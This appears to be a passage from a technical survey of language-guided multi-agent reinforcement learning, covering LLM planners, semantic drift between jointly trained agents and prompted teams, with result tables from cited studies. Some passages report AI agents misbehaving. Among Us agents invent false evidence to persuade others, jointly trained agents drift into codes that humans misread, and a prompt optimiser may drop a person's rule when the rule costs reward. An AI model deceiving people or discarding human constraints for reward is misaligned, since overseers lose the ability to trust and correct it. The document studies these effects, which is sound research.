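A planner can also temporarily override the agents' actions. In *LLM-Mediated Guidance of MARL Systems*, Siedler and Gemp (2025) did this with three simulated firefighting planes learning to put out a forest fire. Every 200 steps, a small language model called the mediator could turn an instruction into destinations for the planes. An ordinary program then steered them there, replacing the actions their policies had chosen. An intervention typically lasted about 120 steps, after which the policies controlled the planes again.

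The instructions came from one of two controllers. The rule-based controller filled a template with the positions of planes and fires, and always told the planes to go to their closest fire. The natural-language controller was another language model, prompted to stand in for a human firefighter, and it generated a new strategy in free-form text. Siedler and Gemp trained ten teams in each condition, with two different mediators.

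| Mediator | Instruction | Total reward | Reward for putting out trees | Hours per training run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | 238 ± 14 | 1.2 ± 0.2 | 2.7 |
| Pharia-1 7B | fixed rule | 438 ± 43 | 13.8 ± 1.4 | 3.0 |
| Pharia-1 7B | free text | 372 ± 24 | 5.9 ± 0.8 | 4.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | fixed rule | 376 ± 22 | 15.8 ± 1.8 | 3.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | free text | 331 ± 40 | 6.7 ± 0.8 | 5.7 |

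Either kind of instruction was much better than none, but the fixed rule earned more than twice as much reward as free text for putting out burning trees. These figures contradict the paper's conclusion that language-model guidance did better than the rule-based version. Both controllers produce sentences, so the experiment doesn't show that language itself is a handicap. It compares one good sentence, written by people who knew the task, with strategies a small model generated from partial information. A human firefighter might have done better than the model, but the experiment had no human participants.

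The planes can't disobey during an intervention, because their own choices have no effect. The instruction therefore overrides any conflicting reward, but only until the intervention ends. The scores come from training runs in which the mediator was often in control, so they don't measure how much of the instructed behaviour the planes would continue on their own.

### Where plans go wrong

A planner that receives a false description of the state can reason correctly and still send an agent to the wrong cupboard. Song and Li come closest to measuring this effect. When they removed the component that estimates uncertainty, success fell from 91 to 83 percent, and the ratio of success with noisy perception to success with clean perception fell from 0.82 to 0.68. The 91 percent can't have been measured entirely with noisy perception, because dividing it by 0.82 gives a clean success rate above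 100 percent. If both success rates were measured with clean perception, the full system succeeds about 75 percent of the time with noise, and the version without the component about 56 percent.

Descriptions can also be accurate but leave out what matters. Li, Qiao and colleagues adapted the game FrozenLake, in which two agents have to cross ice without falling into holes. The observations contain only the agents' coordinates, so an agent has to learn from experience where the holes are. None of the three language-model planners they tried, including SAMA, could solve it, because the holes' locations can't be worked out from common sense.

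SAMA's prompts contain two clear examples of infeasible subgoals. One plan has a chef take an onion from the counter before any onion is there, and the other includes a second barracks although the rules allow only one. Both were written as illustrations for the prompt, so they don't show how often the planner makes such errors. The measured evidence is indirect. Self-reflection clearly improved SAMA's scores, but in most cases only when the planner had more than one trial, even with the option of rewinding the game.

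L2M2 rejects any move that isn't on its list, which prevents invented moves but not listed moves that lead towards a dead end. In Song and Li's experiments, a version without the second language model, which acts as a critic, succeeded in 71 to 77 percent of runs, against 89 to 95 percent for the full system. This version shares its name with an earlier system, LGC-MARL, so it may lack other components as well. *Hierarchical LLM-Based Multi-Agent Framework with Prompt Optimization for Multi-Robot Task Planning* (2026) uses a stricter method, in which language models translate each subtask into a formal planning problem and a classical planner computes the steps. The planner can't produce steps for a problem that has no solution, but it can't detect errors in the translation.

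SAMA pairs subgoals and agents one to one, but two agents can still end up with the same job if the planner has written it twice in different words. In Song and Li's study, conflicts fell from 4.5 per run without the uncertainty component to 3.2 with the full system. This count combines collisions with duplicated assignments, so it doesn't show how often two robots went for the same cup. None of these studies measures duplication separately, although preventing it is one of the main reasons to have a central planner.

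*SyncPlan* (2026), which studies coordinators for fast games, notes that if the model replans late, agents continue with actions that no longer make sense, but if it replans on a fixed schedule, it wastes computation while the old plan is still good. Siedler and Gemp faced a similar trade-off when they chose their 200-step interval. Shorter intervals made the planes' behaviour unstable because of frequent takeovers, and longer ones made the planes slow to respond to the fire. They give no figures for either effect.

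Li, Qiao and colleagues replaced SAMA's way of generating goals with that of DEPS, a single-agent planner that writes the whole sequence at the start and revises it later. Performance fell, which they attribute to a long plan having more chances for a mistake. This is evidence against planning too far ahead, but it doesn't measure the effect of a late answer. A direct test, which none of these systems has had, would keep the planner the same and vary only how long the game runs before the planner's reply arrives.

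None of these studies measured how often agents complete their subgoals but the team still fails. This could happen in the code that Li, Qiao and colleagues published, because the planner reconsiders only when a completion check returns 0.

| Subgoal | What the printed check accepts |
|---|---|
| "Place one onion on the crafting table" (the pot) | any valid ingredient while the pot has room, whether or not a chef has added one |
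| "Build [number] [unit]" | one new unit of the right type, whatever the number |
| "Make onion soup" | any finished soup that contains at least one onion |

An agent told to build four spearmen could therefore earn its reward after the first, and nothing would prompt the planner to check again. The soup check does no harm in SAMA's kitchen, where cooking starts only once the pot holds three onions. In Urgun and Gungor's kitchen, the worthless one-onion soups would have passed the same check. Rewards from the model's checks did slightly worse than hand-written ones in Overcooked and about as well in MiniRTS. Li, Qiao and colleagues suggest that Overcooked was harder because a correct check has to compare the pot before and after the chef acts. The first check in the table omits this comparison.

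## How words lose their meaning when agents train together

In SAMA and L2M2, the language model that assigns subgoals stays fixed while the agents learn, so it keeps using words as people do. But an instructor can also learn from the game alongside the executor, the agent that carries out its instructions. If both earn reward only when the team succeeds, nothing in the reward requires them to keep the English meanings of words. The instructor can say "push red" whenever blue is the right button, and as long as the executor then pushes blue, the pair scores as well as one that uses the words normally. Researchers use the term "semantic drift" when agents' responses to a word move away from its ordinary meaning during training. People will then misread the agents' messages, and the executor may do the opposite of what a person tells it.

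### Two buttons and two sentences

*Multitasking Inhibits Semantic Drift* (Jacob, Lewis and Andreas, 2021) analyses a very small game in which words can lose their meaning. An instructor sees either a triangle or a square and sends one of two messages, "push red" or "push blue". An executor sees only the message and pushes a button. The pair earns a point if the executor pushes red after a triangle or blue after a square, whatever the message was.

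Each agent has a single parameter. The instructor's, θ_I, is the probability that it names the right button. The executor's, θ_E, is the probability that it pushes the button named. The pair succeeds if both do this or if both do the opposite, so the chance of success is

P = θ_I·θ_E + (1 − θ_I)·(1 − θ_E)

This equals 1 when both parameters are 1, and also when both are 0. When both are 0, the agents understand each other perfectly, but they use the words with their English meanings reversed.

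Training nudges each parameter in whichever direction raises P. For very small steps, and up to a constant that only sets the speed, the parameters change at the rates

dθ_I/dt = θ_E − ½

dθ_E/dt = θ_I − ½

Each agent therefore adapts to its partner's habits. Adding the two equations shows that the distance of θ_I + θ_E from 1 grows exponentially, and subtracting them shows that the difference between the agents shrinks. The agents end up sharing a code, and which one they share depends on whether the sum starts above or below 1. If it starts below 1, the executor converges to θ_E = 0.

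Suppose the instructor starts at 0.3 and the executor at 0.6, for a sum of 0.9. The equations then give the following values, with time in arbitrary units.

| Time | Instructor, θ_I | Executor, θ_E | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.46 |
| 0.55 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.53 |
| 2 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.77 |
| 2.3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

At first, the executor interprets the words correctly more often than not. The instructor improves a little early on, because naming the right button usually works. But the instructor still names the wrong button 70 percent of the time, so the executor does better by not pressing the button it names, and unlearns English faster than the instructor learns it. From time 0.55 onwards, both move towards the reversed code. The chance of success rises throughout, so the problem would not show up in the training curve.

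An executor that starts above ½ can drift only if the instructor starts below ½, which is worse than guessing. An instructor that is new to the task could easily start there, because it may not yet know that a triangle calls for red. The executor can't tell from the reward whether the instructor is wrong about the task or is using the words in another sense.

### One executor for two tasks

Jacob and colleagues' remedy is to have several instructors with different tasks share one executor. In the small game, they add an instructor whose task has the buttons swapped, so that a triangle calls for blue and a square for red. Let θ_I1 and θ_I2 be the probabilities that the original and the added instructor say "push red" for a triangle and "push blue" for a square. The rates of change become

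dθ_I1/dt = ½(θ_E − ½)

dθ_I2/dt = −½(θ_E − ½)

dθ_E/dt = ½(θ_I1 − θ_I2)

If both instructors start at 0.3, the executor doesn't change at first. The habit that makes the original instructor unreliable suits the swapped task, so the two tasks pull the executor equally in opposite directions. Each instructor learns from an executor that mostly takes words literally, so the original instructor says "push red" for a triangle more often and the added one says it less often. As their usage diverges, the executor's understanding improves. Jacob and colleagues prove that an executor starting above ½ never drifts under these conditions, wherever the instructors start.

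The reversed code would still earn full reward if all three agents adopted it. Sharing the executor only stops an instructor's early mistakes from leading the executor to that code, and the proof requires both instructors to start at exactly the same value. If the added instructor started at 0.5 and the original one at 0.3, the executor would go from 0.6 to complete reversal under the same equations.

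The proof also uses the simplest possible agents. Each has only one number, so it can't learn one word and forget the other, and the design already assumes that different messages should lead to different actions. Jacob and colleagues leave richer agents and larger vocabularies to future work.

### When "swordman" means "spearman"

Their larger experiments use MiniRTS, the strategy game with typed orders. They started from Hu and colleagues' instructor and executor networks, which imitate human players. They then trained the two networks together with a reward of 1 for a win and −1 for a loss or a draw. The instructor still picked from its fixed list of human instructions, so its sentences stayed grammatical and only their meaning could change.

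For multitask training, Jacob and colleagues made versions of the game that changed how strong the units are against one another. Each version had its own instructor, but all versions shared one executor. To test for drift, they paired the trained executors with the imitation-trained instructor, which had not been jointly trained and so still used words as people had. The table gives the percentage of games won under the original rules.

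| How the executor trained | With its own instructor | With the imitation-trained instructor |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 30.3 | 30.3 |
| Jointly, original game | 65.7 | 48.4 |
| Jointly, original game, three times as long | 86.9 | 59.2 |
| Multitask, three versions of the game | 76.5 | 60.7 |

Joint training more than doubled the win rate, and multitask training raised it further. When paired with the instructor that kept human meanings, the multitask executor had a win rate 12 percentage points higher than the executor trained on a single game. Both executors still did far better than the one trained by imitation, so the words can't have lost all their ordinary meaning.

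The comparison overstates the benefit of multitask training, because the multitask executor had played more games in total, 15,000 in each of three versions. An executor that played 45,000 games of the original version won 59.2 percent with the imitation-trained instructor, close to the multitask executor's 60.7 percent. In three further tests, with instructors trained on other versions, the multitask executor led by 14 to 15 points before the total number of games was made equal and by 2 to 4 points after. Still, the longer training on a single version may have made the executor more dependent on the instructor it trained with. Its win rate fell 28 points when it changed instructors, compared with 16 for the multitask executor. Part of each drop must come from the imitation-trained instructor being a weaker strategist.

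Jacob and colleagues also tested individual words by giving the executors orders such as "build spearman" and tabulating which unit each executor then trained. If an executor always trained the unit named, every entry off the table's diagonal would be zero. The off-diagonal probabilities added up to 2.98 after joint training and 1.98 after multitask training. A word that always produced the wrong unit would add 1, so the errors are equivalent to getting about three words wrong every time after joint training and two after multitask training. The imitation-trained executor already failed to follow some instructions, so without its total it's hard to tell how many of these errors the joint training caused.

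"Swordman" changed meaning more than other words did, drifting towards "spearman". Jacob and colleagues suggest that this happened because spearmen are slightly stronger overall. An executor that misreads "swordman" and trains spearmen therefore wins a little more often, and reinforcement learning strengthens the mistake. The two buttons could swap names because either code earned the same reward, but here a particular misreading earns more. A person with a good reason to want swordmen may then get spearmen. Multitask training can remove this incentive. In one of the added versions of the game, swordmen and spearmen exchange attack strengths, so a misreading that helps in the original could make the executor lose more often.

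### Colour words before and after

*NeLLCom-Lex* (Zhang, Ürker and colleagues, 2025) measured how the meanings of colour words drift when small networks train together. One network, the speaker, sees three colours and says one word to identify the target, and the other, the listener, has to pick it out. Both networks first learned from human players, then trained together to get the target right. For each colour word, Zhang and colleagues measured the distance between the average colour people use it for and the average colour the networks use it for, on a scale where black and white are 100 apart.

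The average distance rose from 20.3 to 47.3 during joint training for agents that could take the other two colours into account. Before this training, one speaker called a green patch "olive" when it appeared beside two similar greens. Afterwards, it called the patch "purple", presumably because none of the colours shown was purple and the word was available for another use.

The increase may overstate how much the meanings of familiar words changed. The speakers used about 13 different words before joint training and 34 afterwards, so the later average includes many words they had hardly used before. Zhang and colleagues describe a trade-off in which joint training made the agents' vocabulary closer to the human one in richness but less closely tied to human meanings.

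### Keeping one side fixed

Early remedies brought human language back into training. *Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017) mixed reinforcement learning with imitation of human negotiators, much as RED later did in MiniRTS. Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020) introduced seeded iterated learning, in which a student model periodically learns from data produced by a teacher trained with reinforcement learning. Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman (2020) added loss terms to stabilise a speaker and a listener learning together to identify pictures.

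*Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* (Lee, Cho and Kiela, 2019) showed that agents' messages can be fluent English and still lose their meaning. The agents translated a text through an intermediate language, and the agent that wrote the intermediate text earned reward for the quality of the final translation. Adding a language model that favoured natural English reduced drift somewhat, but the intermediate text still didn't match the intended meaning, so Lee and colleagues also tied it to images. The result suggests a limit to pulling a policy towards what a language model rates highly, as InstructRL does, because a model that scores only how natural a sentence sounds won't penalise "push red" in place of "push blue".

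A more direct solution is to train only one of the agents. *Towards Developmentally Plausible Rewards* (2025) reports that a fixed listener largely prevents drift because the speaker has to use words the listener already understands, but the speaker can still learn to exploit quirks in how that listener responds. In *Toward Collaborative Reinforcement Learning Agents that Communicate Through Text-Based Natural Language*, Eloff and Engelbrecht (2021) first trained a maze guide and its blind follower separately, each with a fixed, hand-written program as its partner, using a vocabulary of 31 English words. Together the two agents solved every maze, although their English was not always perfect.

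A speaker can still adapt its language in useful ways when the listener is fixed. Vaduguru, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication*, trained a model to describe pictures to a fixed listener, preferring the shortest description that the listener understood. When the model then played with people, its messages became up to 41 percent shorter over a game, and the people's success rose by about 15 percent. Training for success alone was not enough, because the messages then grew 7 percent longer. The model's words do take on special uses, but the person can learn them as they develop.

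Some current systems, such as *E³-Orch (2026)*, train only the language model that plans and delegates, and freeze the agents that carry out its orders. Training therefore can't change how those agents interpret an order, though the planner might still learn odd wordings that happen to work on them.

### When talking costs points

Sadler, Hakimov and Schlangen (2024), in *Sharing the Cost of Success*, add another pressure on words by charging for them. A guide knows which puzzle piece on a board is the target but can't move anything, and a follower moves a gripper but can't speak. Silence costs the guide nothing, "yes this way" or "not this piece" costs 1, a direction such as "go left" costs 2, and a description such as "take the green W" costs 3. The follower pays 2 for a move, 3 for taking a piece and nothing for waiting. The pair's score is

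S = ½(S_time + S_effort) + S_outcome

where S_outcome is 1 for the correct piece and −1 otherwise, and the other two terms fall as the pair uses more time and effort.

Sadler and colleagues warn that if both agents learn from scratch, "left" may come to mean right. The penalties could make such shifts more likely, since a guide that used "not this way" to mean "go left" would lose one point fewer each time. To give the words a stable meaning, the researchers first trained a guide with a hand-written follower that takes words literally. They then froze this guide while a new follower learned from it, before letting the two train together.

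| Pair | Success on small boards (%) | Success on large boards (%) | Effort per step on small boards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written guide and follower | 100 | 98 | 1.36 |
| Learned guide, hand-written follower | 100 | 90 | 1.51 |
| Frozen learned guide, learned follower | 99 | 93 | 1.77 |
| The same two after further joint training | 96 | 69 | 1.71 |
| Both learning together from the start | 95 | 55 | 1.63 |

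The agents trained only on small boards. Joint training reduced the effort, partly because the guides learned to stay silent more often, but the jointly trained pairs did much worse on large boards. Either a private code suited to small boards or ordinary overfitting could explain this. The comparison is also uneven, because Sadler and colleagues tested the final version of the further-trained pair, whereas they normally kept the version that did best in validation.

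The published results don't include a test that pairs the jointly trained guide with the hand-written follower again, which would have been a simple way to check whether "left" still meant left. The guide couldn't change the meaning of the words for the target's colour, shape and position, because it chose only the order in which to mention these properties and a program filled in their true values.

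### Language models that learn together

Pre-trained language models start with a far better command of English than any of these agents, but the same reward can still make them drift from ordinary English. In *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Sarkar, Liu, Xia and Sadigh (2025) trained models with 1.5 billion parameters to play a version of Among Us. Four crewmates try to finish their tasks while a hidden imposter kills them. When somebody reports a body, the players discuss what they have seen and vote to eject a suspect.

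The training included a penalty for moving away from the original language model. When Sarkar and colleagues set this penalty too low, the discussions turned into random word-pieces after a few rounds of training, and the crewmates stopped improving.

A stranger convention sometimes appeared when all the crewmates learned at once. They stopped speaking and voted out whoever spoke, since only the imposter still did. This won nearly every game in the first round of training, but it would have failed if the imposter had known the convention or if one of the crewmates had not. Sarkar and colleagues prevented it by keeping one crewmate frozen, so the others had to remain intelligible to a partner that wasn't learning with them.

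The final crewmates held discussions in English and won twice as often as crewmates trained by reinforcement learning on the game's rewards alone. But they often invented evidence. A speaker's extra reward was

r = B_after − B_before

where B is the sum of the probabilities that the living crewmates assign to the true imposter. A false report earns as much as a true one if it persuades the others equally well. "Player Green is leaving Room (0,1)" still refers to the usual player and room, but it is no longer good evidence that anyone saw this happen. A dictionary-style comparison of words with actions, like the one for MiniRTS, would miss this change.

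Sarkar and colleagues describe these failures but don't measure how common they were or how far the meanings of particular words had moved. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured semantic drift in the messages between language-model agents that train together by reinforcement learning. *Optima (2024)* rewards agents during training for success, brevity and readable messages, and cuts the number of tokens by up to 90 percent. But readable text can have the wrong meaning, as it did with Lee and colleagues' translation agents. *Xeno-Interpretability (2026)* raises the same possibility for current models, whose messages might stay grammatical while their effect depends on internal states that human readers can't recover from the text.

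The closest recent measurements are of models that work alone. In *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, Sullivan and Koller (2026) trained three small models on school mathematics problems. They trained some copies by reinforcement learning with a reward only for the final answer, and others by imitation of written solutions. They prove that the answer-only reward does not limit how far a model's reasoning text can drift from human language, whereas imitation does.

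To test legibility, they showed other language models parts of each solution, without the problem, and asked them to guess its final answer. On a summary measure, solutions from reinforcement learning were less legible than those from imitation by 0.24 for Llama and 0.17 for Gemma, with almost no difference for Qwen. The untrained Qwen model could already solve many of the problems, which fits Sullivan and Koller's hypothesis that drift accompanies learning new behaviour. The models had only 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and the test covered a single dataset.

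Sullivan and Koller also tested how well copies of the same model, trained in separate runs, understood one another's solutions. For Llama and Gemma, copies trained by reinforcement learning understood each other less well than copies trained by imitation, so each run had probably drifted in its own direction. Toquebiau and colleagues found that teams of agents that exchange messages generally performed worse when their members came from separately trained teams. Agents whose messages had been grounded with LangGround lost about as much performance as agents with a private code. Agents that never communicated were largely unaffected, which suggests that mismatched messages caused much of the loss.

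## Directing teams of language models by prompt

Separately trained teams can misunderstand each other because each has its own way of using messages. Pre-trained language models already share a language, so people can direct a team of them by writing prompts, the texts that each model reads before it acts. A program translates between words and the environment, so the agents need no separate grounding step. People can give the team a new goal by writing a new instruction, without retraining the models. But the agents haven't been trained to carry out that instruction together, and they often lose track of a long task or of each other.

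### The parts of a prompted team

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Collab-Overcooked*, tested pairs of language models in a divided kitchen. Alice has the ingredients, the dishes, a chopping board and a blender. Bob has the pot and the oven, and delivers the finished food. They share only a counter, and only one of them knows the recipe. Prompted teams like this one combine some or all of the following parts:

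- goal text, such as "make a dish of tomato soup"
- role text, which tells one agent what it can do, so that Bob's prompt lists cooking and baking but not chopping
- messages, with which Bob can ask Alice to take an apple from the dispenser and put it on the counter
- memory, a record of earlier events that each agent keeps for itself or the whole team shares
- a lead agent, a language model that writes instructions for the others (Alice and Bob have none)

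In this kitchen, the prompts are about 2,000 tokens long because they also explain the rules and the exact format for actions and requests. A program has to read the replies, so a team can fail by writing them in the wrong format. *MASLab* (2025) examined AgentVerse, a framework for building such teams, running on a 14-billion-parameter model. Badly formatted replies caused 57 percent of AgentVerse's errors on mathematics problems and 53 percent on a test of general knowledge.

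### How far a prompt alone gets a team

Sun, Zhang and colleagues wrote 30 cooking tasks at six levels of difficulty, based on how many actions the agents have to do for each other. Each pair of agents had one and a half times the shortest possible time to finish a task. The table gives the percentage of 50 runs in which the pair delivered the right dish.

| Model | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | Level 6 |
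|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94 | 86 | 68 | 34 | 2 | 4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 88 | 76 | 56 | 22 | 4 | 6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 70 | 42 | 22 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| o1-mini | 70 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Ten human participants were nearly perfect at every level. The models generally understood the goal, and most were better at carrying out a partner's request than at working out what to request. They did well on the first joint action and worse on each later one. Spelling out the recipe as one action per step helped, but accuracy still fell as the recipe went on. When Sun, Zhang and colleagues moved a late step to the start of the recipe, the models handled it much better. The models therefore had more trouble keeping track of a long procedure than with the step itself, so a team given a list of orders is likely to follow the first ones best.

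These models date from 2024 or earlier, so the scores are a poor guide to what current models can do. Newer models seem to do better but still have limits, since GPT-6 Astra struggled in Teymoorianfard and colleagues' hospital tasks.

*PARTNR* (Chang, Chhablani and colleagues, 2024) is a larger test, with 100,000 written household tasks for a robot and a human in simulated homes, such as removing the candles from the dining table before bringing the plates. A program checks each result, including the order where order matters. In the first three rows below, Llama 3.1 70B controls the robot, the simulated human or both. In the other rows, real people take part using a keyboard and mouse. The two groups of rows used different controls, so step counts are comparable only within each group.

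| Who does the task | Success (%) | Average steps |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 73 | 2,519 |
| Two agents directed by one model | 74 | 2,298 |
| Two agents with a model each | 73 | 3,295 |
| One person | 93 | 3,047 |
| Two people | 93 | 2,370 |
| A person and a robot with the prompted model | 91 | 4,268 |
| A person and a robot with a smaller, fine-tuned model | 92 | 3,443 |

In PARTNR, two language models with separate prompts took longer than one, although two people were faster than one. The two agents repeated each other's work or did things the task didn't require. When one model directed both, they finished slightly sooner than a single agent, so the agents lost time mainly because they didn't know each other's plans. Success was also 27 percent lower on tasks with a required order than on tasks without constraints. This comparison is the closest PARTNR comes to measuring whether agents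 obey a rule.

Chang and colleagues report a best success rate of 30 percent without special help, against 93 percent for people. That comparison covers perception and movement as well as planning and teamwork. The 73 percent in the table assumes perfect perception and movement. Success fell to 57 percent with learned movement skills, and to 30 percent when the agents also had to recognise objects from their own camera images.

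Success rates don't show whether a team failed by disobeying its instructions. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) looked for causes of failure in 1,642 records of teams at work, mostly with models of GPT-4o's generation. Disobeying the task specification accounted for 11.8 percent of the failures they found, and disobeying a role specification for 1.5 percent. These are shares of failures, so they don't measure how often agents follow their instructions. The classification separately counts losing the conversation history and ignoring a teammate's input, which a user might well regard as failures to follow instructions too.

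Agents rarely disobeyed their roles, but clearer role descriptions still raised success by 9.4 percent. A badly written role can presumably do harm even when the agent follows it. Errors can also arise when one agent hands work to another. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) classifies failures among agents that each keep a private record. It treats distorting the scope of a delegated task as a sharper form of disobeying the task specification.

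### Rewriting the prompts from experience

People can improve a team's prompts by hand, but they have to find out which agent caused a failure. *LangMARL*, from April 2026, automates this work. It treats the text in each agent's prompt as that agent's policy and imitates a method with a central critic, using words where ordinary training uses numbers:

1. The agents play several episodes, each acting on its own policy text and a description of what it observes.
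2. A language model that acts as critic reads the complete record of an episode and writes, for each agent, how its actions helped or harmed the result.
3. Another model call turns each comment into a suggested change to that agent's policy text.
4. A further call merges the suggestions from all the episodes, keeping the changes that recur and discarding the odd ones, and a last call rewrites the policy.

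For agent i, this amounts to

πᵢ ← Rewrite(πᵢ, Merge(Δ₁, …, Δ_K)), where Δₖ = Suggest(πᵢ, Cᵢ(τₖ))

Here πᵢ is the policy text, τₖ is the record of episode k, and Cᵢ(τₖ) is the critic's comment on agent i. *LangMARL* calls Δₖ a language gradient. The analogy is loose because a small enough step along a true gradient is certain to improve the result, while following a written suggestion might not.

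The game experiments used GPT-4o-mini and five rounds of rewriting. The table compares the average scores with those of a fixed prompt that asks for step-by-step reasoning and those of the best other method in each game. In Reflexion, agents write down lessons from their failures, while TextGrad and Symbolic turn written feedback on the result into changes to the prompts.

| Game | Fixed prompt | Best other method | LangMARL |
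|---|---|---|---|
| Overcooked, Forced Coordination | 73.3 | 138.5 (Reflexion) | 148.9 |
| Overcooked, Coordination Ring | 140.0 | 163.8 (TextGrad) | 184.4 |
| Overcooked, Counter Circuit | 40.0 | 68.7 (Reflexion) | 77.8 |
| Overcooked, Asymmetric Advantages | 226.7 | 232.4 (Symbolic) | 244.4 |
| Overcooked, Cramped Room | 126.7 | 151.1 (Reflexion) | 171.4 |
| Pistonball, 10 agents | −0.9 | 33.5 (TextGrad) | 37.2 |
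| Pistonball, 20 agents | −11.5 | 14.3 (TextGrad) | 22.9 |

Simply rewriting the prompts brought most of the improvement in several games. In Forced Coordination, for example, Reflexion gained 65 points over the fixed prompt, and LangMARL gained 76. The averages come without a measure of spread, so some of the smaller leads may be due to chance. Separate comments for each agent seem to matter, since scores in both games dropped clearly when all the agents learned from the shared result alone. On question answering, mathematics and programming, where the experiments used the older GPT-3.5, LangMARL led the next best method by only 1 to 3 percentage points.

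The rewriting can change what a person originally asked for. In one programming example, two agents began as interchangeable problem solvers. After five rounds, one wrote the code and the other reviewed it, though no prompt had specified these roles. That was an improvement, but the same process could also remove a rule. If the prompt includes the rule "leave the left cutting board free", and the team would deliver more soup by using the board, the critic might well recommend dropping the rule, because it judges actions by their effect on the result. None of the experiments includes such a rule. To protect one, a designer could keep it in a part of the prompt that the optimiser can't edit, or have the critic check for violations.

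The method also needs many model calls. With N agents and K episodes, each round takes 2NK calls for comments and suggestions, plus 2N for merging and rewriting. A team of 20 with five episodes needs 240 calls per round, on top of those the agents make to choose actions. *LangMARL* acknowledges that tasks with hundreds of steps, such as developing software, remain hard because errors accumulate and the critic has to trace a late result to an early action.

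### Keeping the agents' views together

LangMARL corrects agents between episodes, but they can also lose coordination during one. Park, Kang and Kwon call this "coordination drift" in *Improving Multi-Agent Coordination with a Drift-Aware RL Objective*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026. Unlike in semantic drift, the words keep their meaning while the agents' pictures of the situation diverge. Suppose one chef sees two onions in the pot and goes to fetch a third, while the other, out of sight, is already carrying one. Each makes a sensible decision, but they end up with an onion too many, and each now plans from an outdated picture of the kitchen.

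Park and colleagues' system, DriCo, adds a coordinator that combines information from all the agents into a shared context. Each agent has a language-model planner that sets its next subgoal and an actor that uses learned Q-values to choose its moves. The coordinator is trained on preferences between shared contexts, favoring those under which the agents drift apart less. Park and colleagues also built a version of Overcooked for language models that tests teams on recipe combinations absent from training. They report that DriCo made coordination more stable and reduced drift.

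ICCO's coordinator also gave robots with narrow views a common direction, but its reward included a term for following the instruction. DriCo's objective favours agreement among the agents, who can agree on a wrong reading of an order. If both chefs wrongly believe the customer wants onion soup, they may work together smoothly and deliver the wrong dish.

### Dividing the authority to give orders

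A lead agent can become a bottleneck in a fast game, because the game continues while the model computes a response. *STRATA* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by giving three agents separate areas of authority in the strategy game Red Alert.

| Agent | What it sees | What it decides |
|---|---|---|
| Strategy | economy, technology, total forces, pressure from the enemy, advice from earlier matches | the current priority, and orders to the other two agents |
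| Logistics | cash, production queues, repairs needed | construction, production and repairs |
| Tactics | its own units, nearby enemies, the current objective | defence, regrouping and attacks |

The strategy agent might tell the logistics agent to keep up basic production and the tactics agent to protect the ore fields. Each chooses its own actions and follows its last order until a new one arrives. The tactics agent can therefore respond to a raid without waiting for the strategy agent, but it can also spend time on an outdated order.

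After every match, a fourth agent reviews the record and proposes lessons. Lessons that hold up over several matches become "experience cards", which the strategy agent receives when they fit the situation. For example, when the team has fewer than six infantry units, one card advises building a small mixed group and stopping when cash falls below 300. The review agent also withdraws advice that proves too general, such as always attacking once the team has completed its technology.

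Tian and colleagues had the system collect 16 cards over 80 matches against a built-in opponent. The team then won three of ten matches without the cards and all ten matches with them. If the cards made no difference, a split this uneven would occur about three times in a thousand. However, every match used the same map, the same starting seed and the same model, GLM-5.1, and the opponent was the one the system had faced while collecting the cards. The cards may describe only how to beat that opponent on that map. The three agents also had the same division of authority in both conditions, so the result is evidence about written advice but not about whether three agents are better than one.

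Experience cards resemble the prior policy in InstructRL, since they express preferences of varying strength that the strategy agent weighs against the situation. People can also easily read and edit them. But the review agent revises the cards based on what happens in matches. Starting from the same 16 cards, it came to advise spending on vehicles until only about 100 cash was left against an opponent that attacks early, and keeping much larger reserves against one that defends. The review agent might also revise a card written by a coach, such as "never attack first", but Tian and colleagues don't test this.

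A better lead agent doesn't necessarily make a team more successful. In *Beyond Sequential Interaction* (2026), a planner divides computer tasks among models that work in parallel. Teams with the same workers completed 39.2 percent of a set of tasks whether GPT-5.4 or Seed-1.8 led them, although GPT-5.4's plans took 33 sequential steps and Seed-1.8's took 41. Dividing the work also means that one mistake at the boundary between two workers can make the whole task fail.

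### Whether the wording changes how the group works

Systems such as LangMARL change so much text at once that it is hard to tell what effect any one sentence has. Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, used a much simpler game to compare prompts that differ in a few sentences. Each of ten agents picks a number from 0 to 50, and the group wins if the numbers add up to a hidden target. The agents can't communicate and don't know the size of the group. After each round, they learn only whether the total was too high or too low.

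Repeatedly halving the range is efficient for a lone player, but it fails when everybody does it. Suppose the target is 123. All ten agents first say 25, and the total of 250 is too high. They then say 12, and 120 is too low. Further halving brings them to 13, for a total of 130, and after that they can only alternate between 120 and 130. To win, three agents have to say 13 and seven have to say 12, even though all ten have received the same feedback.

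Riedl ran 200 groups of GPT-4.1 agents with each of three prompts. The first explained the game and told the agents to start by halving the range. The second added a character for each agent, such as a Serbian quantum computing engineer who loves classical music. The third kept the characters and asked the agents, as a secondary approach, to consider what the others might guess and to complement them.

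The third prompt changed how the groups behaved. Riedl measured how well the current guesses of three agents together predict the group's next error, after removing trends over time. This measure was around zero with the first two prompts and clearly positive with the third. The agents also settled into more distinct habits, with some guessing high and others low. But the success rate did not differ significantly between the three prompts. Riedl estimates that the third raised success indirectly by about 3 percentage points, with a margin of error that just includes zero.

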